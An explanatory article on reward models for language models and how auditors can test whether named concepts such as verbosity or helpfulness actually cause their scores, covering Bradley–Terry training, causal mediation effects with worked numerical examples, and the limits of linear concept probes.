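# Testing whether a reward model's interpretable concepts cause its scores

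## Reward models and the concepts said to explain them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models use reward models because human raters cannot grade every response produced during training. The score comes without an explanation, so researchers describe it in terms of concepts, which are properties people can name, such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. A concept may help cause the score, or it may only correlate with high scores. A reward model can rank responses accurately in either case.

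### Learning from preferences

The training data consist of pairs. An annotator, human or automatic, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

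where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Response A explains a method, and the reasons for it, at some length; response B is a one-line tip. If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of winning. Training compares that figure with the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, so 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to shrink the average penalty over the whole data set.

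Only the difference between scores matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would yield the same 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the result as an absolute measure.

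The annotator's mark also records only that A won, not whether it won for being helpful or for being long. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry training on this ground, because the model has to infer the reasons from statistical patterns across similar pairs. If longer responses in the data also tended to be more helpful, a rule that scores length and a rule that scores helpfulness will fit the marks about equally well. More data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data leave the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size.

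Developers use a trained reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by score. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare finished language models using a related tool, the LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade answers.

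*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. On most prompts, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four. The top model in the paper's ranking averaged 84.1. This average measures how often a model ranks the responses correctly, but it doesn't show which properties of the responses produced the ranking.

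Some laboratories now use reward models that reason in words instead of only outputting a number. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional scalar reward models with a generative one that reasons with the help of rubrics, for tasks that a program cannot check. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring each. The question of whether concepts cause the scores still applies to these models, because a model can write a reason that did not produce its grade.

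### Layers, activations and the scalar head

A scalar reward model usually starts life as a language model. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. These internal numbers are the activations. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from what it receives and adds the result back in. An ordinary language model ends with a component that chooses the next token. In a reward model, developers put a scalar head in its place:

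$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token after the final layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With three entries instead of thousands, response A might have $h = (3, -1, 4.8)$ and the head might have $w = (0.8, 0.4, 0)$ and $b = 0$, which gives $2.4 - 0.4 + 0 = 2.0$.

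A real reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in $h$. The layers add their results together, so $h$ is a sum and the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, uses this split. Nadaf warns against reading it as a list of causes. Later layers take earlier results as input and process them nonlinearly, so removing a component changes more than its own term in the sum.

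### Where a concept can sit

In the simplest case, verbosity is a property of the response text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such properties by counting characters (for length), exclamation marks, and the symbols that make text bold. No such count exists for helpfulness, which a rater or another model has to assess.

A concept can also be a direction in the activations. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) obtains a length direction by averaging $h$ over wordy correct answers and subtracting the average over concise correct answers to the same questions. How far a new response's $h$ extends along that direction measures its verbosity. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns, called features, which people then name. Nadaf compared directions for several concepts with the weights $w$,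 using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Skywork model the cosine was 0.323 for verbosity and 0.290 for helpfulness, so movement along either direction raises the score. It was also positive for both confidence (0.261) and hedging (0.245), although one would expect those two to oppose each other. All these directions may share a common component, and in any case a direction's name is a hypothesis about what it represents.

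Some reward models have concepts built in as labelled intermediate outputs. ArmoRM, presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into a score. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model with ten concepts. A concept can also be an entry in a written rubric or a reason that an LLM judge writes, such as that the answer is padded.

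So "verbosity" may refer to a character count, a direction, a predicted rating or a sentence. These can conflict for the same response, and a causal finding about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

### Four claims about a concept

Someone who reports that verbosity "explains" a reward model's scores could mean any of the following.

1. Verbosity can be read from the model: its activations contain enough information to tell wordy responses from concise ones.
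2. Verbosity predicts the score: wordier responses tend to score higher, or lower.
3. Changing verbosity in the text changes the score.
4. Verbosity carries the effect of the text on the score: when one response outscores another, some of the gap arises because the two differ in verbosity.

The small example above shows that the first claim can be true without the others. Suppose the third entry of $h$, 4.8, is the length of response A in hundreds of words. We can then read the length exactly from that entry, but its weight is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. A list of 4,096 numbers can hold plenty of information that the head does not use.

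A stronger claim is that a concept predicts the score, but this still doesn't show that the concept causes it. Fein and colleagues correlated response length with score on the *RewardBench 2* data. The rank correlation was 0.611 for an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, and 0.267 for the much newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A model that scores responses only on helpfulness could produce either correlation if helpful responses tend to be longer.

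Fein and colleagues tested the third claim by changing the length themselves. For school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then had a language model pad the correct one to 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the short version but picked the padded one at a high rate, so its apparent accuracy on the padded version came from a bias toward length. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, making them pick the concise wrong answer more often.

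Fein and colleagues describe the newer Skywork model as one of those overcorrected in this way, yet its scores correlated positively with length. An auditor who had only the correlation would have got the direction of the effect wrong, at least for mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the correlation comes from a broad mix of prompts and the padding test from arithmetic, and a language model that pads an answer may also make it clumsier. Still, it shows that the second claim can hold while the third holds with the opposite sign.

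The fourth claim is about how much of a score each concept accounts for. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical reward model in which 40% of a high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. With the same split in the tablecloth example, 0.6 of A's lead of 1.5 would come from helpfulness and 0.9 from length. If length stopped counting, the lead would shrink to 0.6 and A's chance of winning would fall from 82% to 65%. A padding test measures how the score changes when someone adds words, which is not enough to calculate these shares because they also depend on how much the two responses differ in length. If A and B were equally long, none of the lead would come from length, however strongly padding changed the score.

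### The causal graph, and what it means to intervene

A causal graph makes the fourth claim precise. The graph has three nodes, for the response, its verbosity and the score. One arrow runs from the response to verbosity and another from verbosity to the score, forming the path through the concept. A third arrow runs directly from the response to the score and represents the effects of everything else about the response, such as its helpfulness, correctness and tone. Verbosity is a mediator in this graph, a variable through which one variable affects another. The fourth claim is that some of the response's effect on the score passes through verbosity.

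If helpfulness is the mediator instead, the effect of verbosity becomes part of the path that bypasses helpfulness. But helpfulness and verbosity are not independent, since adding a useful step to an explanation also makes it longer. A fuller graph would need arrows or common causes connecting them.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. Sorting a thousand responses by length and comparing their scores is observation. The long responses will also differ from the short ones in topic, difficulty and author, and any of these may cause the difference in score. Changing the length of one response while keeping everything else the same is an intervention. On the graph, this erases the arrows into verbosity, because the experimenter now sets its value.

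Reward models are convenient subjects for causal tests because an auditor with access to the model can score the same response twice with one thing altered. It is hard, however, to alter only one thing. Adding words to a response also changes other things about it. Pushing the activations along a verbosity direction leaves the text alone, but may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Overwriting a labelled verbosity rating is easy, but it tests only the steps after the rating. Deleting a judge's remark about padding leaves the padding in the answer being judged.

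### What the difference means for an auditor

Auditors look at reward models because the language model inherits whatever the score favours, and training tends to amplify it. A common way to correct a length bias is to estimate how strongly the score goes with length on a set of audit responses, then subtract the part attributed to length. Length then has no linear weight in the score on those responses, by construction, so checking the same responses again proves little. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this removes an association, not a cause. They also prove that, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audit response, no measurement confined to those responses can distinguish a real fix from a change that shifts the problem to another property or makes the score worse.

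Their experiment shows this shift. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against the newer Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in a response. They did four training runs at each of three penalty settings, including zero, which makes this an intervention in the sense just given. Responses got shorter, as intended. The penalised models also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though their results on a multiple-choice test did not change. With the penalty at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training itself.

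This result comes from one small model and one reward model, and other pairings might behave better. Still, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported the evidence needed to confirm that the bias was really fixed. They recommend checking the responses a model produces after it has been optimised against the corrected score, and tracking confidence and sycophancy in those responses as well as length.

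## What direct and indirect effects measure

Anyone who claims that verbosity carries part of a response's effect on its score must specify which scores to subtract from which. This problem first arose in epidemiology, where Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. One such question, from *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), is how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then gave the definitions a general form that covers both linear and nonlinear models, and gave them most of their current names. For a reward model, the exposure is a change to the response, the intermediate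 variable is a concept, and the outcome is the score.

### Four effects

The total effect of rewriting a response is the rewrite's score minus the original's, with the concept free to change along with everything else.

The controlled direct effect is how much the rewrite changes the score when an experimenter holds the concept at the same chosen value for every response. A developer who planned to force all responses to the same verbosity would want this number, because it is the effect the rewrite would still have then.

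For the natural direct effect, the experimenter also holds the concept fixed, but at the value it had in each original, so a wordy original stays wordy. Pearl illustrates this with sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect of sex is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them, while each man kept his own qualifications.

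The natural indirect effect measures the rest of the rewrite's effect. The rewrite stays in place, and only the concept changes, from its value in the original to its value in the rewrite.

In symbols, let $T=0$ stand for the original text and $T=1$ for the rewrite. $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ are the values the concept takes in each. $R(t,m)$ is the score when the text is in state $t$ and somebody sets the concept to $m$. With $E$ for the average over prompts,

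$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= E[R(1,M(1)) - R(0,M(0))]\\
\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= E[R(1,m) - R(0,m)]\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= E[R(1,M(0)) - R(0,M(0))]\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= E[R(1,M(1)) - R(1,M(0))]
\end{aligned}$$

The two natural effects add up to the total effect because $R(1,M(0))$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. This term combines the new text with the old value of the concept. In medicine, nobody can observe its equivalent, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and at most one of the two outcomes occurs. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers who estimate natural effects from ordinary data therefore need strong assumptions about confounding.

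An auditor with access to a reward model can have it score the same prompt any number of times. If the concept is a number inside the model, the auditor can record its value while the model processes the original text, then set it to that value while the model processes the rewrite. If the concept is a property of the text, such as verbosity, the auditor needs a version of the rewrite that is as verbose as the original, and there may be no such text.

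### A worked example

Suppose a reward model computes

$$R = 0.5M + 0.8T + 0.3TM,$$

where $M$ is the level of detail in a response and the rewrite raises it from 1 to 3. Each unit of detail adds 0.5 in the original text. The rewrite adds 0.8 by other means, such as a better tone. The last term is an interaction, which makes detail worth more in the rewritten text, 0.8 per unit instead of 0.5. There are four scores to compare.

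| | Detail at 1 | Detail at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rewritten text | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Only the original's score of 0.5 and the rewrite's score of 3.2 occur without an intervention. The total effect is their difference, 2.7. The natural direct effect is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, because the text changes while detail stays at 1. The natural indirect effect is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6, or 59% of the total.

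The controlled direct effect depends on the level at which the experimenter fixes detail. It is 1.1 at a level of 1 and 3.2 − 1.5 = 1.7 at a level of 3. The first figure equals the natural direct effect only because this original has a level of 1. If half of a set of originals were at 1 and half at 3, the natural direct effect would be the average, 1.4. Pearl derives the general rule that, in simple unconfounded models, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled ones, weighted by how often each value of the concept occurs in the originals.

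An auditor could equally well measure the contribution of detail in the original text, where raising detail from 1 to 3 moves the score from 0.5 to 1.5. This gives an indirect effect of 1.0, or 37% of the total. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect this way. Robins and Greenland had defined the 1.6 version as the "total indirect effect", but later papers often call it the natural indirect effect, including *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) and *MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026). Two auditors could therefore report natural indirect effects of 37% and 59% for the same reward model, and both be correct.

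### What the interaction does to "share mediated"

The two versions differ by 0.6, which is the interaction coefficient, 0.3, times the two-unit rise in detail. This part of the score appears only when the text and the level of detail change together. Counting it toward detail gives 59%, and counting it toward the rest of the rewrite gives 37%. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The direct effect of 1.1 therefore goes with the indirect effect of 1.6, and the direct effect of 1.7 goes with the indirect effect of 1.0. Adding 1.1 and 1.0 gives a sum 0.6 short of the total. Without the interaction, the total effect would be 1.8 and both methods would give an indirect effect of 1.0, or 56%.

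Pearl's aspirin example, with one assumption added, is an extreme case of this. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug doesn't work without it. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, then it mediates 100% of the benefit when its contribution is measured with the drug and 0% when measured without. A reward model that gave credit for detail only in correct answers would produce the same percentages for a rewrite that both corrected an answer and added the detail.

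Robins and Greenland concluded that, when exposure and intermediate interact, even a trial that randomizes both cannot separate direct from indirect effects. Part of the difficulty was missing data, since no patient can be in two arms of a trial at once. An auditor who can fill in all four cells of the table has the missing data, but still has to decide whether to count the 0.6 as part of the direct or the indirect effect, because more measurements cannot settle that question.

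The share also depends on the scale. Pearl notes that a ratio or some other comparison could replace the difference between outcomes. For reward models, an obvious alternative is the Bradley–Terry probability that the rewrite beats the original. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 93.7% when the rewrite leads by 2.7. With detail held at 1, the lead is 1.1 and the probability is 75.0%, so detail accounts for 18.7 of the 43.7 percentage points, or 43%. In the original text, it accounts for 23.1 points, or 53%. The version that gave the larger share on the score scale now gives the smaller one. An auditor should therefore publish the effects in stated units, and give both versions of the share if they differ by much.

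Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not reliably give the indirect effect, as Miles shows. Suppose the rewrite in the example left detail at 1. The total effect would be 1.1, and none of it would go through detail. The controlled direct effect with detail held at 3 would still be 1.7, so the subtraction would give −0.6. The remainder can come from mediation or from interaction, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Pearl explains that there is no "controlled indirect effect" to use instead, because holding variables constant can block the path through the concept but not the direct path.

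### Hard cases

Direct and indirect effects can cancel. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also lowers the risk of it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises that risk. Suppose a rewrite adds a useful step to an answer. The gain in helpfulness raises the score by 1.2 and the extra words lower it by 1.2, as could happen with the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize padding. The total effect is zero even though helpfulness has an indirect effect of 1.2, so comparing the two answers' scores would reveal neither effect. If the extra words lowered the score by only 0.9, the total effect would be 0.3 and helpfulness would "mediate" 400% of it, a figure that is arithmetically correct but useless as a description.

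A concept may also change the score when an experimenter sets it by hand, even though no real change to the response changes the concept. Its indirect effect is then zero. For a yes-or-no mediator, Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, calculate the indirect effect by multiplying how much the mediator changes the outcome by how much the treatment changes the probability of the mediator, so the effect is zero if either factor is zero. In one of their test cases, a software agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they look for intermediate events with a large indirect effect. Standing one step from the goal is a poor candidate because, although it is necessary for success, bringing it about is no easier than reaching the goal.

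A rewrite can change a concept that affects the score without changing the score through that concept. Miles gives an example with a three-level mediator. Applied to a reward model, a rewrite lowers a concept from level 2 to level 1, but the score is the same at both levels and would change only at level 3. Miles counts this as no mediation, but allows that some people may prefer a looser definition under which it would count. The stricter definition suits an audit better because the aim is to explain differences between responses that the reward model actually has to score. Under this definition, a finding of "no mediation" applies only to the kind of rewrite the auditor tried, since a different kind might raise the concept to level 3.

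A concept can correlate with the score without affecting it. Suppose a rewrite makes answers both more helpful and longer, but the score depends only on helpfulness. Length will correlate with the score, but its indirect effect is zero because changing length alone does not change the score. The definition handles this case correctly as long as the auditor can change one concept without the other. If the auditor studies only length, the direct effect includes the whole contribution of helpfulness. A direct effect is therefore any effect that bypasses the chosen concept, and it may well pass through another concept that nobody has measured.

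A concept may also mediate only for some prompts. If hedging adds 2.0 to the score on a tenth of prompts and nothing on the rest, the average indirect effect is 0.2, the same as for a concept that adds 0.2 everywhere. If it adds 1.0 on half the prompts and subtracts 1.0 on the other half, the average is zero. Miles points out that studies of people can never identify individual indirect effects, so researchers must rely on averages. An auditor who can set the concept inside a reward model can compute the effect for each prompt and publish the distribution.

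### Several concepts at once

Some reward models have many candidate mediators, such as ArmoRM's 19 ratings. The simplest approach is to treat them as a block. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) defines a joint natural indirect effect, which is the change in outcome when all the mediators switch together from their old values to their new ones. It has the same form as the effect for one mediator, with a list of values in place of one. It measures how much the concepts explain together, but not how much each contributes.

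Splitting the indirect effect among concepts is harder if one concept affects another. Suppose a rewrite adds a second useful step to an answer that had one, adds a hundred-word preamble, and improves the tone. Each step takes a hundred words, so the length rises from 100 to 300 words. The score rises by 0.9 for each added step, falls by 0.3 for each added hundred words, and rises by 0.5 for the better tone. The total effect is 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the joint indirect effect through steps and length is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

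Taken separately, length has an indirect effect of −0.6, for the 200 extra words, and the extra step has an indirect effect of 0.6, which is 0.9 for its content minus 0.3 for the words it needs. These add up to zero instead of 0.3 because both include the penalty for the words in the new step. Zhou and Wodtke avoid this double counting by splitting the total into path-specific effects. Here these would be a direct effect of 0.5, an effect of −0.3 through length alone (the preamble), and an effect of 0.6 through the step, including the words it adds. They warn that when mediators depend on each other, there is in general no unique way to give each its own share. The equations in this example are known and additive, so the 0.6 can be split into 0.9 for the step's content and −0.3 for its words, but an auditor would still have to decide whether to attribute the −0.3 to the step or to length.

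This method also requires the auditor to know which concept affects which, and for concepts such as honesty and helpfulness that is often unclear. Interventional effects are a way around this. Instead of giving each response the value of the concept that it would have had, the experimenter gives it a random draw from the values that occur across responses. For a single concept,

$$\text{interventional indirect effect} = E[R(1,G(1)) - R(1,G(0))],$$

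where $G(1)$ is a random draw from the values of the concept in rewritten responses and $G(0)$ is a draw from its values in originals. Researchers can draw from the whole set or separately within groups of similar prompts. They can estimate this effect from data even when the treatment changes some third variable that affects both mediator and outcome, a situation in which they generally cannot estimate the natural effects.

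Vansteelandt and Daniel extended the approach to several mediators in 2017. The experimenter shifts the distribution of one concept at a time and draws the others independently. The residual, the part of the joint effect that these shifts don't explain, comes from changes in the statistical dependence between the concepts.

The residual can be the whole effect. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to an answer that is correct and shows its working, and 0 to any other. Half the original answers are correct, and half show working, independently of each other. A quarter have both, so the average score is 0.25. Rewriting the answers doesn't change which ones are correct, and half still show working, but now these are exactly the correct ones. The average rises to 0.5. Neither concept has become more common, so the interventional effect of each is zero, and the residual is 0.25. The natural indirect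 effect of showing working is 0.25, because it is calculated answer by answer and so includes the gain from moving the working to correct answers.

### Miles's objection, and the reply

Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even when the concept mediates no effect for any individual. Suppose half the prompts are opinion questions, where a rewrite adds hedging but hedging has no effect on the score. The other half are factual questions, where hedging would add 1 point but the rewrite never adds any. The rewrite changes no response's score through hedging, so the natural indirect effect is zero. However, the rewrite raises the overall frequency of hedging from 0 to one half, and hedging adds half a point on average, so the interventional effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is non-zero because the random draws put hedging into factual answers that the rewrite would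 have left without it.

*When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) derives a formula for the difference between natural and interventional indirect effects. For a yes-or-no mediator and a randomized treatment, the natural effect minus the interventional one is a covariance that measures whether the treatment changes the mediator in the same cases where the mediator changes the outcome. In the hedging example, this covariance is −0.25. The two effects can therefore differ whenever a concept mediates for only some prompts.

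Here the auditor could fix the error by drawing separately for opinion and factual questions, because the rewrite does not change the type of question. In Miles's counterexample, the treatment affects the variable that divides the cases. The interventional effect can then come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 even with no mediation in any individual. Drawing within levels of the dividing variable does not help, and the result can then lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

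VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this objection in a 2017 passage that Miles quotes. They reply that an interventional effect could be non-zero without mediation only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator the treatment changes would have to be entirely different from those for whom the mediator matters. Such complete separation seems unlikely for a reward model. Miles accepts that a non-zero interventional effect indicates some mediation if complete separation is ruled out, but proves that the effect can still have the wrong sign. Suppose a rewrite adds hedging on 10% of prompts, where hedging earns a point, and removes it on 50%, where it makes no difference. On the other 40%, hedging would earn a point, but the rewrite doesn't change it. The natural indirect effect is 0.1. The interventional effect is −0.2, because hedging becomes less common by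 40 percentage points and is worth half a point on average.

In their basic form, interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with data on housing vouchers, using neighbourhood poverty and the number of house moves as mediators and mental health as the outcome. They estimated a total effect of 0.084, while the interventional effects summed to 0.002. They call these estimates purely illustrative because they lacked access to the restricted version of the data.

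A better defence of interventional effects is that they measure something else worth knowing. Miles describes them as comparisons of two policies, each of which sets the treatment and then assigns the mediator at random from a given distribution. A developer would want this number if they planned to return the overall frequency of hedging to its old level, regardless of which answers contained it. For researchers who want to study mechanisms but cannot estimate natural effects, Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, proposes measures based on replacing the information that one variable passes to another with noise, and proves that they are zero whenever nothing passes along that path. The natural indirect effect is the better choice for an auditor who can set a concept separately for each response, because it is based on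 how the rewrite changed that response.

### When a concept genuinely mediates

To claim that a concept mediates a reward model's scores, an auditor should show that the natural indirect effect differs from zero for the kinds of change that real responses undergo. Showing that the score moves when an experimenter sets the concept to an unusual value isn't enough. An average near zero can also hide effects of opposite sign, so the auditor should look at individual prompts before concluding that there is no mediation.

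The indirect effect also has to be large enough relative to the total effect to matter. In the worked example, detail accounts for between 37% and 59% of the rewrite's effect, which is substantial by either count. An indirect effect of 0.02 out of a total of 2.7 would be real but explain almost nothing. If the effects cancel and the total is close to zero, the auditor should compare the indirect effect with the direct effect instead of dividing by the total.

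Finally, the variable has to measure the concept it is named after, which the formulas above don't test. If $M$ in the example were labeled "honesty" but tracked how confident an answer sounds, the indirect effect would still be 1.6, and the conclusion that the reward model rewards honesty would be false. To check the label, an auditor could use answers that have only one of the two properties, such as a candid admission of uncertainty and a confident falsehood. A variable that measures honesty should be higher for the admission.

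## What concept probing shows and what it cannot show

The easiest way to look for a concept inside a reward model is to fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the concept can be predicted from the activations.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model represents verbosity. The auditor collects several thousand responses, labels each one wordy or concise, and runs them through the reward model with its weights frozen. For each response, the auditor records $h$, the vector of activations from which the scalar head computes the score.

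A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on these lists. It estimates the probability that a response is wordy as

$$P(\text{wordy}) = \sigma(v \cdot h + c),$$

where $v$ is a list of weights as long as $h$ and $c$ is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts $v$ and $c$ to shrink the same kind of penalty as in Bradley–Terry training, but leaves the reward model itself unchanged. The fitted $v$ is the probe's direction for verbosity.

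A difference-of-means direction, such as the length direction that Fein and colleagues used, needs only the average of $h$ in each group:

$$v = \mu_{\text{wordy}} - \mu_{\text{concise}}.$$

A new response counts as wordy if its $h$ lies beyond the midpoint of the two averages along $v$.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) considers a case where a second property's direction overlaps with the concept's. Logistic regression tilts $v$ away from the concept to cancel the interference, which helps it classify. The difference of means stays on the concept as long as the second property is equally common in both groups. Matched pairs, such as a padded and a concise version of the same answer, help meet this condition because whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction (*Probing and Steering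 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on responses that were not used to fit the probe. Marks and Tegmark, for example, fitted their probes on 80% of a data set and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the fitting data proves little, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can nearly always fit any labelling of 4,000 responses, even a random one. Held-out accuracy also needs a baseline, because if 90% of the responses are concise, a probe that always predicts "concise" scores 90%.

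A probe that does well on held-out data may still be detecting a different concept from the one being tested. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to separate likely from unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes did well on Spanish–English translations, where the true statements were also the likely ones, but did worse than chance on some data where the true statements were the less likely ones.

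### The case for probing: MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, a benchmark that is the most developed use of probes on reward models. Its six dimensions are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, the benchmark trains a linear classifier on $h$ from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tests it on about 1,000 others. Each dimension has two labels in the easy version and three in the hard version. On the easy version, the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model.

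The best evidence for the benchmark comes from a training experiment. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using five amounts of preference data and two base models. They used each reward model to train the same language model by reinforcement learning, and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. On every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and this win rate was above 0.8. For overall quality, the extended version of *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether reward models rank responses correctly. The probes' correlations are impressive because the probes never use the reward model's score.

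But the ten reward models differed in training data and base model, and either difference could improve both the probe results and the final language model. So the correlation supports probe accuracy as a predictor, at least among reward models built this way. It doesn't show that a reward model produces a harmless language model *because* it uses the harmlessness information in its activations to compute its score.

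The accuracies are also hard to interpret. The training data for complexity contain 12,016 basic responses and 1,859 expert ones, so a probe that always answered "basic" would be right 87% of the time. Several unrelated reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity in the test, which suggests that their probes always give the more common label. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, also scores 71.7% on both the easy and the hard version of helpfulness. A probe that always answered "helpful" would produce this pattern, because that label covers the same responses in both versions. If that is the explanation, the 70.8% for the Skywork model that Nadaf studied is no better than a constant answer. The Skywork model's 89.0% on harmlessness is more informative because those labels are nearly balanced.

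Wang, Huo and colleagues also propose inference-time probing, which aims to identify the dimensions behind an individual score. They cluster labelled responses by their activations and measure how far a new response's $h$ lies from the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on the corresponding dimension. In a reinforcement learning run, they discarded responses that were far from every centre. The resulting model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with about 57% with no discarding and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

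This suggests that a large distance is a useful warning that a score may be unreliable, because the response is unlike the labelled examples. But distance does not measure how much the score relies on a concept. It counts every entry of $h$ equally, while the head gives each entry its own weight, so two responses can be far apart and still have the same score. In one of the paper's examples, a response to a question about making a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness centres. It could lie there because of its topic, even if the head does not use that information.

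### Predicting choices from concepts

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, work from the text instead of the activations. They collected 800 pairs of responses in each of eight domains, including food, law, software and safety. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read half of the pairs and proposed concepts that might explain the choices. It then compared the two responses in each remaining pair on every relevant concept, recording 1 if the first response was better, −1 if the second was, and 0 for a tie. These values form a concept vector, which a logistic regression uses to predict the choice. Each concept's weight is the sum of a part common to all domains and a part specific to one.

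Calderon and colleagues fitted this regression to the choices of people, two reward models and nine LLM-judge set-ups. On held-out pairs, it predicted about 66% of people's choices, 70% of the reward models' and 78–85% of the judges', compared with 50% for guessing. For people, this matched the best black-box predictor they tried. Unlike people, who are inconsistent, a reward model always gives the same response the same score, so the regression's failure to predict the other 30% of the reward models' choices must come from properties that the concept vectors leave out, errors in the vectors, or combinations of concepts that a linear formula cannot express.

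The published explanations convert each weight into a "lift", the relative rise in the predicted probability of winning when a response gains one step on a concept. For evenly matched responses, a weight of 0.1 raises the probability from 50% to about 52.5%, a lift of 5%. The formula holds the other concepts fixed, but in real responses they may vary together. If expert-sounding answers also tend to be accurate, the regression may give most of the weight to one of the two concepts, especially because its penalty pushes weights to zero. "Accuracy" and "Factuality" received no weight in the explanation of people's preferences, though both ranked near the top for the judge GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues suggest this is because non-expert readers struggle to check facts. Another reason could be that the two concepts overlap with "Expertise", which received a high weight.

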